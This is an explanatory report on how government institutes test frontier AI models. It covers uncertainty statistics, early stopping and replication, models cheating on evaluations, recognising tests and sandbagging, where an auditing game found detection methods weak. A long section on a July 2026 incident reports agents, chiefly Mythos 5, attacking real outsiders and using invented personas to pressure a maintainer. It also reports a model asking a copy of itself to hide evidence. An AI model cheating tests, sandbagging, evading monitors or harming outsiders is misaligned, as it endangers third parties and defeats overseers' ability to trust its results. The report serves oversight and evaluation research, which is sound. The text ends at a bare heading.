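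A hierarchical model estimates each task's success rate partly from the results on similar tasks, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose a model fails all five attempts at one task but averages 40% on similar ones. Taken alone, the five failures suggest a rate of zero, which is hard to believe after so few attempts. A simplified version of the calculation takes a weighted average of the two figures:

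estimate = w × (rate on this task) + (1 − w) × (average on similar tasks)

The weight w grows with the number of attempts and with how much the true rates of similar tasks vary. If those rates typically differ from their average by 20 points, w is about 0.45 here and the estimate is about 22%. After 50 failures, w would be about 0.9 and the estimate about 4%.

Partial pooling works well when the tasks are similar. If the failed task needs a skill that the model lacks, the method will make the model look more capable than it is until enough failures have accumulated. For a safety institute, overestimating capability is probably the better mistake, but the method could also underestimate it by averaging a surprising success on one dangerous task with failures elsewhere.

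*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four ways of calculating uncertainty. The methods that ignored the grouping of the data gave biased estimates, which could lead researchers to see differences between models where none existed. Hierarchical models gave the most stable results when data were scarce. The researchers have made these models available in their tool, HiBayES, so an independent comparison would be useful. The field has not settled on one approach. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* mostly avoids the Bayesian methods that HiBayES uses, though it acknowledges that one of its own recommendations supports using them.

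The choice matters most near a safety threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a rule that treats a model as worrying once it answers 25% of a benchmark's questions correctly. Few people would call a model that scores 24.9% harmless and one that scores 25.1% dangerous. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the chance that the true figure is above 25% is about 49% for the first model and 51% for the second. A sensible rule would set a limit on how large that chance can be before somebody has to act. Statistics can't supply that limit, because it depends on how harmful it would be to miss a dangerous model and how harmful to delay a safe one.

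### When to stop testing

Repeating a task soon adds little information, so a tester who runs every task the same number of times will waste many runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a free tool that checks the results during a test and stops sampling where more runs would add little. One rule stops sampling when the interval around an estimate is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points wide, and the other stops it when the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

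The second rule is easy to misread because it stops a test when more repeats no longer narrow the interval, even if the interval is still wide and the answer imprecise. The tool records which rule it applied, and a published result should include that record.

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested the tool in nine settings, with three types of score and three levels of performance. He ran all of the roughly 2,000 planned trials in each setting and recorded where the tool would have stopped. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, stopping early changed the score by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

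Those savings come from a design with ten repeats per question, so a test with fewer repeats would save less. All nine settings used public question-and-answer or writing benchmarks. None used long agent tasks, where savings would be most valuable because each run is expensive.

Early stopping is most dangerous when successes are rare, because a single success may be what the test is looking for. When a model's estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so the test runs for longer. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time, and Pilditch tested the safeguard separately. An institute looking for a rare but catastrophic ability would do well to switch off early stopping until it has tried the safeguard on its own tasks.

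### Whether another institute would get the same score

A margin of error accounts for chance variation within one team's test, but not for the choices another team would have made differently, such as the prompt, the budget or the grader. Several institutes can find out directly how much these choices matter by testing the same model and comparing results.

The international network has organised such exercises, including one on AI agents whose results AISI announced in July 2025. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, and aimed to improve methods for testing agents. A joint test is a sensible way to do this, because when institutes get different results for the same version of a model, the difference must come from either chance or the testing.

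The network's *Best Practice* describes several causes of disagreement unrelated to the tested model's training. A model's answers can vary between identical runs even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, because of how the provider's computers batch requests. Different companies can also get materially different results from the same model, for instance because one stores its parameters less precisely to save memory, so two institutes following the same protocol could in effect test different products.

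To catch such problems, the network advises evaluators to compare a small first run with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This helps find a broken setup, but an independent tester who looks for bugs only when their score disagrees with the developer's will gradually bring their results into line with the developer's, even when the developer is wrong.

The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In February 2026 it published a list of key practices and open questions on measurement, which NIST and AISI both announced. In July the members met in Seoul to continue that work, and the *Best Practice* followed the same month. Its advice is mainly for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests.

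Much of that advice is about what to keep and publish so that others can repeat a test. Evaluators should save complete logs of what the tested model and any AI grader wrote. They should also record the exact versions of the model and test code, the model's reasoning setting, whether its safeguards were on, and which company ran it. They should report results with a margin of error. The network also endorses preregistration, AISI's existing practice of planning the experiments and report in advance.

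These are good practices, and a test that ignores them is hard to trust. But the document covers only automated question-and-answer tests. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, studies of how models tend to behave, and uplift studies, and it refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing agents. Governments rely most on these other tests to judge danger, and teams have the most freedom to make different choices when running them.

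The network's document also doesn't cover how to interpret results. NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, which the network built on, does include a stage for analysis and reporting, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

The network left open whether a version of a test that uses less compute still counts as good practice, and what evaluators with little money should do first. AISI's findings suggest caution about using less compute, at least when a model fails hard cyber tasks.

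## Models that cheat or recognise a test

A margin of error allows for luck, and human grading can correct a biased AI grader, but neither helps if the model isn't doing the task the testers intended. A model that cheats passes a task without the skill it should measure, so its score is too high. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. A model that sandbags performs below its ability, either because somebody trained it to or because it chose to. For a government looking for dangerous models, cheating mostly causes false alarms. Test recognition and sandbagging are worse because they can make a dangerous model look safe.

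### Passing without the skill

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. The word doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. In AISI's hacking challenges, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer.

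To count the cases, AISI had another AI model read the full record of each run and flag any cheating. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false positives, and used cases they had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. The counts are minimums because the monitor can miss cases.

All five models in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If AISI ran the other models about as often as GPT-5.4, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

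AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. CAISI's *Background* to its own work on cheating cites a study that did find a link. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common tests, which a model could pass only by cheating, and more capable models generally cheated more. The two findings may be compatible, because more capable models can solve more tasks honestly on an ordinary test but could not do so on the impossible versions.

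AISI's figures count both successful and failed attempts to cheat. Staff also manually check transcripts from every capability evaluation that AISI publishes, and AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. It can't make a stronger claim because reviewers may miss some cheating.

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI searched the centre's old transcripts for successful cheating. They found the highest rate in CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, in which a model has to exploit a particular known vulnerability. In at least 4.8% of runs, the model passed by cheating, for instance by overloading the server until it crashed. On two public benchmarks, one of hacking challenges and one of software bugs, each kind of cheating they found accounted for between 0.1% and 0.3% of runs. Rates this low barely change an average score, but they matter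 more when testers are looking for a single success at something dangerous.

These percentages aren't comparable with AISI's, partly because CAISI defines cheating by its effect on the measurement. It counts a solution as cheating when it exploits a gap between what the task should measure and how the testers built it, even if the model broke no stated rule. For example, CAISI had not told models that they couldn't look up walkthroughs for the hacking challenges. A model that looked one up may have been blameless, but its score was still a poor measure of its hacking ability. Loopholes also make comparisons between models unfair, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions scores lower than one that doesn't.

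Once testers have found a run with cheating, they have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, at a 50% success rate, depended almost entirely on the scoring:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
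| Count as failures (METR's usual practice) | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

None of these treatments is satisfactory. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting the run as a success credits the model with a skill it never showed, and discarding such runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considered none of the three figures robust, so it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, Sol's developer, to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

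Cheating is also harder to judge in cyber tests, because real attackers don't follow rules either. Finding a walkthrough online shows little, since few real targets have a published walkthrough, but breaking into the scoring system shows some hacking ability, even if it isn't the kind the task was meant to test. That run should be scored as a failure, but a government should still want to know about it.

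### Recognising a test

Apollo Research (2025) used the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability and tendency to notice that someone is testing it. It compared the problem to people behaving differently when they know a researcher is watching. At the time, Apollo thought it unlikely that models were using this awareness to hide dangerous abilities.

Testers can search a model's reasoning and answers for remarks about being in a test, or they can show the model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Searching misses a model that notices the test but doesn't mention it. Asking shows whether a model can recognise a test when prompted, but not whether it would have considered the possibility on its own.

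In transcripts of AISI's research-sabotage scenarios, Souly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without a reasoning step and 36.3% with one. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. Raising the possibility also doesn't necessarily mean that a model believed it was being tested, because models often did so and later treated the scenario as real.

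Mythos Preview could tell AISI's April 2026 sabotage scenarios from real use when asked. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports Anthropic's finding that the model also privately considered, unprompted, whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests. The rate was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy, where a false result would do most harm. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the next model in the series, Mythos 5, also showed significant awareness of evaluations and did not always put it into words. Counting only written mentions of testing therefore underestimates how often models notice a test.

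Recognising a test can make a model look better or worse than it is, though it is usually safer to assume that the model looks better. A model that thinks its targets are fake may attack them more freely, which is why AISI was cautious about GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks.

AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, also from April 2026, describes how hard it is for testers to remove the clues. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and asked it to find out how and why it was there. At first, AISI blocked all outside connections, leaving only the internal channels the agent needed to reach language models.

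OpenClaw identified AISI by name from traces in the network settings, and worked out a staff member's full name. It also found a list of more than a thousand fine-tuned models and used it to reconstruct an accurate timeline of some of AISI's research. It concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. After each round AISI removed or hid some of the clues, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

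The study suggests that a model that looked for such clues would probably find some. It doesn't show how often models look, because AISI had told OpenClaw to investigate. Removing every detail may not help, because an unnaturally bare environment is itself a sign of a test. Some tasks, such as those in AISI's sabotage scenarios, are so sensitive that even a perfectly realistic environment can't hide the test.

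### Sandbagging and the auditing game

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test and a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, which is known as sandbagging. Because the researchers supplied the motive, the experiment shows that a model can sandbag, but not that models do so in government tests. AISI searched its past test data for overt signs of sandbagging and found none, but it did find some evaluation awareness and some soft refusals.

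That result is reassuring only if sandbagging leaves overt signs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that AISI ran between two teams of three or four people to find out how well testers can detect sandbagging. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. Cedar underperformed on many tests and Oak only on hacking challenges. The red team had trained both to imitate a weaker model so that their mistakes looked natural. A hidden trigger restored their performance, which let the red team prove that they still had the ability. The other three models were not sandbagging, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to mislead the blue team. The third, Yew, was a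 small model padded to look like a larger one.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It correctly suspected Oak, but it also suspected all three innocent models, and the only model it was confident should be deployed was Cedar, the other guilty model. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one innocent model, but dropped its suspicion of Oak, so it ended with two out of five correct. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

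The researchers studied ten methods, three of them only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging:

| Method | What testers do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | Look for implausible mistakes | Missed Cedar and raised false alarms |
| Prompting | Look for unusual jumps in score under different prompts | Unreliable, because innocent models jumped too |
| User persona attacks | Have the model write the user's side of a conversation, in case it gives itself away | No help |
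| Deception probes | Use a simple classifier to look for dishonesty in internal activity | Pointed to Cedar, but double negatives set them off |
| Sandbagging probes (after the game) | Do the same with a classifier trained on deliberate underperformance | About as useful as deception probes; missed Oak |
| Fuzzing (after the game) | Add random noise to the model's weights and see whether scores rise | Ambiguous |
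| Sparse autoencoders (after the game) | Break internal activity into features that people can interpret | Some suspicious features, but a risk of false alarms |
| Training on the same test | Train the model on one correct solution | Restored both sandbaggers' performance, but also improved some innocent models |
| Training on a different test | See whether the improvement carries over | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
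| Anti-refusal training | Train the model to stop refusing requests | No help |

The blue team might have done better if it had trusted its deception probes, which pointed to Cedar in many tests. But the team couldn't confirm that the probes measured deception, and saw them react to harmless habits of speech. It also ran out of time to train any model on the hacking challenges. When the researchers did this after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

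Training on a single worked solution was the most effective method, but a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. One model that hadn't been holding back gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. Most models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves.

For this reason, AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* concludes that training is a reliable way to remove sandbagging but a less reliable way to detect it. Removing it may be enough to estimate what a model can do, but detection still matters because a model that hides its abilities may be deceptive in other ways. Training also requires a correct solution to learn from, which is hard to provide for open-ended research, and a level of access that outside testers often lack.

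Real sandbagging might be easier to catch than sandbagging in the game. A model that chose to sandbag would probably have to reason about when and how to do it, and testers might be able to read that reasoning. But such a model might also resist training in a way that Cedar and Oak did not. The evidence also comes from only one blue team and two sandbaggers, both based on the same original model.

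### Reading the transcripts

The main remedy for cheating is to examine the full record of what a model did, not only its final score. This transcript analysis can also reveal faults in the test, such as a broken tool. People used to do it by hand, but long agent tasks have made the transcripts too long and too numerous. Reading GPT-5.4's 475 runs at 20 minutes each would take one person about 158 hours, or four working weeks, and some pre-release tests last less than one week.

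Institutes therefore have AI models read the transcripts first. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with AI reviewers that flag too much, having people check the flagged cases, and then refining the reviewers' instructions. CAISI also combines the judgements of several AI reviewers. These reviewers often mistook unusual but legitimate solutions for cheating, and became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution. If people had to read only the flagged tenth of GPT-5.4's runs, it would take them about 16 hours instead of 158.

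AISI has built open tools for the same job, including Inspect Scout and, in October 2026, Transect, which AISI says helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Developers review transcripts on a much larger scale. Anthropic's first scan of its records for cases of models reaching the internet during tests flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Anthropic used Claude to review them.

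Preventing cheating is easier than finding it afterwards. CAISI has rewritten unclear rules and now runs its coding tests offline. In cyber tests, it lets models install software but visit only approved websites. A real attacker would have the whole internet, so a test that blocks legitimate research may underestimate what the attacker could do.

Testers can't rely on a model's own account of what it did. In AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also incomplete. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the cheating in 40%. A reviewer can still catch this cheating from the model's actions. Sandbagging is harder to detect, because the model only has to get an answer wrong, and a deliberate mistake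 can look exactly like an honest one.

### What a negative result is worth

When a test finds no dangerous ability or misbehaviour, the best reason to believe the result is that current models' misbehaviour is fairly easy to notice. METR makes this argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating and attempts at concealment were fairly obvious. OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company, which OpenAI shared, and METR takes this as a sign that monitoring would also have caught something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. A second reason applies only to dangerous abilities. In AISI's game, training on a single example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, so a model that still fails after testers have trained it on a task probably can't do it.

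METR's argument has a weakness, which METR partly acknowledges, because catching a lot of careless misbehaviour doesn't show how much careful misbehaviour went unnoticed. METR says it could become *more* worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In one kind of incident that OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR's reassurance also depends on what OpenAI chose to share, and OpenAI had the right to approve the published text, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

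The case against relying on negative results is that a dangerous model might produce the same result as a safe one. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging. If their method catches half of all sandbaggers and wrongly flags one innocent model in ten, a clean result reduces the chance to about 6%:

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.06

If the method flags innocent models as often as sandbaggers, a clean result leaves a 10% chance of sandbagging at 10%, no matter how many hours the testers spent. In the first phase of AISI's game, the blue team flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three innocent models. Five models are too few to estimate error rates, but the outcome gives little reason to trust a clean result from the same methods.

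These doubts are more serious for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. Testers can train a model to do its best on a task if they have correct solutions and fine-tuning access, which they often lack. They have no comparable way to make it behave as it would if nobody were testing it. A finding of "no sabotage" from a model that can recognise the test is therefore weak evidence about what it would do elsewhere, while a finding that a model lacks an ability can be much stronger.

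## Keeping dangerous tests contained

A hacking test gives a model attack tools, a target and many hours to keep trying. Testers usually also turn off the developer's filters. If the test machine has an internet connection, the model's own judgement about what the task includes may be almost all that keeps it from attacking real targets. That judgement failed during a test at AISI in July 2026.

### The July 2026 incident

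In the test, AISI compared two cyber ranges using 122 runs by seven models. Each run took place on an isolated virtual machine, but AISI deliberately left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. Between 25 and 28 July, some agents used the connection to act against people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. A week later, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

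In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also tried to get other people, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. It left accounts and messages online that later agents working on the same challenge found and used.

AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect outside the test. It said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and they worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties.

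According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models shared the remaining 44 runs, about nine each. A model that attacked outsiders in one run out of five would still have about a 13% chance (0.8⁹) of completing nine runs without an attack, so these models' clean records are weak evidence that they wouldn't attack. Mythos 5's rate of 21% is also hard to interpret, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not independent.

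Several of the causes were AISI's mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by exceeding the task's limits. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it did not think that models trained to behave well needed to be told. But the prompts don't explain everything, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

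AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It responded quickly on 28 July, but the activity had begun three days earlier, and only general network monitoring detected it. AISI called the test a "controlled evaluation", which overstates its control, because nobody was watching what the agents did online.

AISI had worried more about agents breaking out of their sandboxes, and in March 2026 it published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether they can. None of the agents in July tried to break out. They didn't need to, because AISI had given them internet access.

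### What AISI changed

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test, and a review of how it designs evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that AISI had made all three changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test, which was previously the default for cyber ranges. They also check that the agent can solve the task by the intended route.

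By then AISI could resume most of its evaluation work, but it described the changes as one phase of a longer effort. In August it had also begun checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed and planning an independent review with METR. By late October, it was sharing the transcripts with METR for that review.

### Why Mythos 5 targeted real people

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". An innocent explanation would be that it had reasonably mistaken them for characters in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on 23 October 2026, introduced a study of whether it had.

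In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in simulation. When an agent's record grows too long for it to read at once, its software replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, or that the agent was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

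With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when left to continue the task, it kept preparing or attempting an attack in all 25 runs that had all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%.

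Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often continued after agreeing that the attack would cause harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, this gap between what models said and what they did was clear in only three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached the conclusions that let it carry on. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file that many programmers keep for their AI assistants. In 12%, it treated the year, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

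Järviniemi and colleagues take the invalid arguments as evidence of motivated reasoning because they all supported the same conclusion. But the maintainer was real, so a model that had simply started with the wrong assumption would also have produced bad arguments on only one side. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 attacked even when it could say correctly who would be harmed. Its answers also moved further towards "simulated" as it worked, although it had learned nothing to justify the change.

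The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking scenarios to find out whether the behaviour went beyond one incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

A rate of zero can have different causes. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might attack if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, but Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains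 the improvement. AISI seems right to be cautious, since its experiments can't separate the two explanations.

### What a test loses without the internet

The simplest way to protect outsiders is to disconnect the test from the internet. How much this limits the test depends on what it is meant to measure. To find out whether a model can take over a particular simulated network, testers can install the usual tools in advance, and the missing connection matters fairly little. It matters more when they want to know what a criminal with the whole internet could do with the model.

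A list of approved websites, which CAISI already uses for its cyber tests, is a sensible compromise, but it would not have prevented the July attack if it had allowed full access to GitHub. GitHub is an obvious place to get tools, and it is also where Mythos 5 approached the maintainer. Testers would also have to let agents download from a site but not post there, or give them a copy of the material they need.

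Testers can also have an AI model simulate the internet, as AISI did in its follow-up experiments, but the tested model may detect the simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left Astra out of their main analysis of the incident.

However, a model can still cause harm when it believes it is in a simulation. An agent put the real maintainer at risk by treating them as part of an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are fake. This is good advice for deciding whether to worry, but it doesn't help testers estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use.

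For tests of hacking ability, the loss of realism is usually worth accepting. Testers can explain in their report that a score is somewhat low, but an open test can affect the maintainer, who never agreed to take part. The choice is harder for tests of behaviour, because the open connection in July revealed something that a simulation might have missed. Even so, no tester could reasonably expose strangers to an attack to learn that.

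### The developers' incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during the company's cyber evaluations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Their behaviour was therefore more excusable than that of the agents at AISI. The incidents also show that deciding to run a test offline does little to contain it unless somebody checks that it is disconnected.

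Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed the fourth, from January, which staff came across only in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

OpenAI's agents were involved in a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. In July, iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) had reported that an OpenAI agent spent days hacking a company and that, according to sources, OpenAI did not notice for a week. This was apparently the same case. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents at Meta and Google. AISI noticed its own incident sooner than Anthropic did, and sooner than OpenAI did if the sources are right. This was partly luck, because the agent happened to use a kind of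 connection that set off an alert.

### Guidance for containing tests

In autumn 2026, NIST announced *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, guidance from its testing centre, CAISSI. The guidance covers training as well as evaluation, which makes sense because a model can act on the outside world before anyone formally tests it. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned on 12 October that risks now emerge during development. AISI offered to help companies develop better practices but did not seek to make them compulsory.

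Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments*, covers tests in which agents have tools, credentials or network access, or in which testers have weakened a model's safeguards. It recommends that organisations:

- work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access;
- give it only limited permissions, with credentials that expire quickly and that staff can revoke;
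- practise emergency shutdowns, so that operators know they can isolate a system or stop a test.

The guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The three runs in which Mythos 5 ignored "DO NOT ATTACK" support that warning. Clear instructions are still worth giving, since they made a large difference in the tests of Astra.

Monitoring has a similar weakness if it relies on what a model writes about its plans. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. A network rule that blocks an agent from posting still works when the agent wrongly concludes that posting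 is fine and its reasoning misleads the monitor.

### What the incident did to AISI's authority

Willison (2026), a software developer, introduced AISI's report with the words "It happened again" and said the institute had accidentally attacked other companies. Country News saw evidence of lax safeguards in agent testing. The criticism is fair, because the institute made a mistake similar to those of the companies whose models it was set up to check. It also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved.

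The incident is particularly awkward because developers give AISI access voluntarily. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judge that AISI has been highly effective but point out that it relies on developers' goodwill, which it could lose by mishandling a test.

AISI deserves credit for its disclosure. It published its report a week after finding the problem, listed its own errors alongside the model's, and later released a study that other researchers can criticise. Anthropic shared findings with AISI during the investigation, even though they reflected badly on its model, and OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release. Both companies evidently still thought the institute was worth working with.

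The disclosure is a good reason to trust what AISI reports, including about itself. It is a much weaker reason to trust AISI with unprotected models, since an organisation can be honest about one accident and still have another. The new controls and METR's review matter more for that second kind of trust than AISI's candour in the August report.

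## Government comparisons of Chinese and open-weight models

Most of the tests described so far needed the developer's cooperation. A government can test an open-weight model without asking, because anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights. CAISI, the American centre, downloads the weights of Chinese models from Hugging Face and runs them on its own cloud servers. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish the results.

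To measure how far behind a Chinese model is, CAISI also has to test the leading American models, and that part of the comparison still depends on their developers' consent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes running those models with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off, which normally requires the developer's help. If American companies withdrew that help, the government could still test Chinese models, but it would have much less to compare them with.

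### From DeepSeek V3.1 to V4 Pro

CAISI's first report of this kind, published in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The American models' lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best of them solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1. CAISI also found that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

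In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It solved 40% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. But it scored 93.1% on one set of competition mathematics problems, compared with GPT-5's 91.8%.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, based on nine benchmarks in five fields (CAISI, 2026). It was the first model in the series whose headline result was a lag expressed in months. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on mathematics and science questions. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, it solved about 32%, which CAISI estimated from a subset, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting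 programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

To combine such different scores, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each field equal weight. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

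The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is a poor fit for V4 Pro. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6, released about two months earlier, on all three mathematics benchmarks but did much worse at hacking. The eight-month lag is therefore an average of a small or non-existent lag in some fields and a longer one in others.

### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

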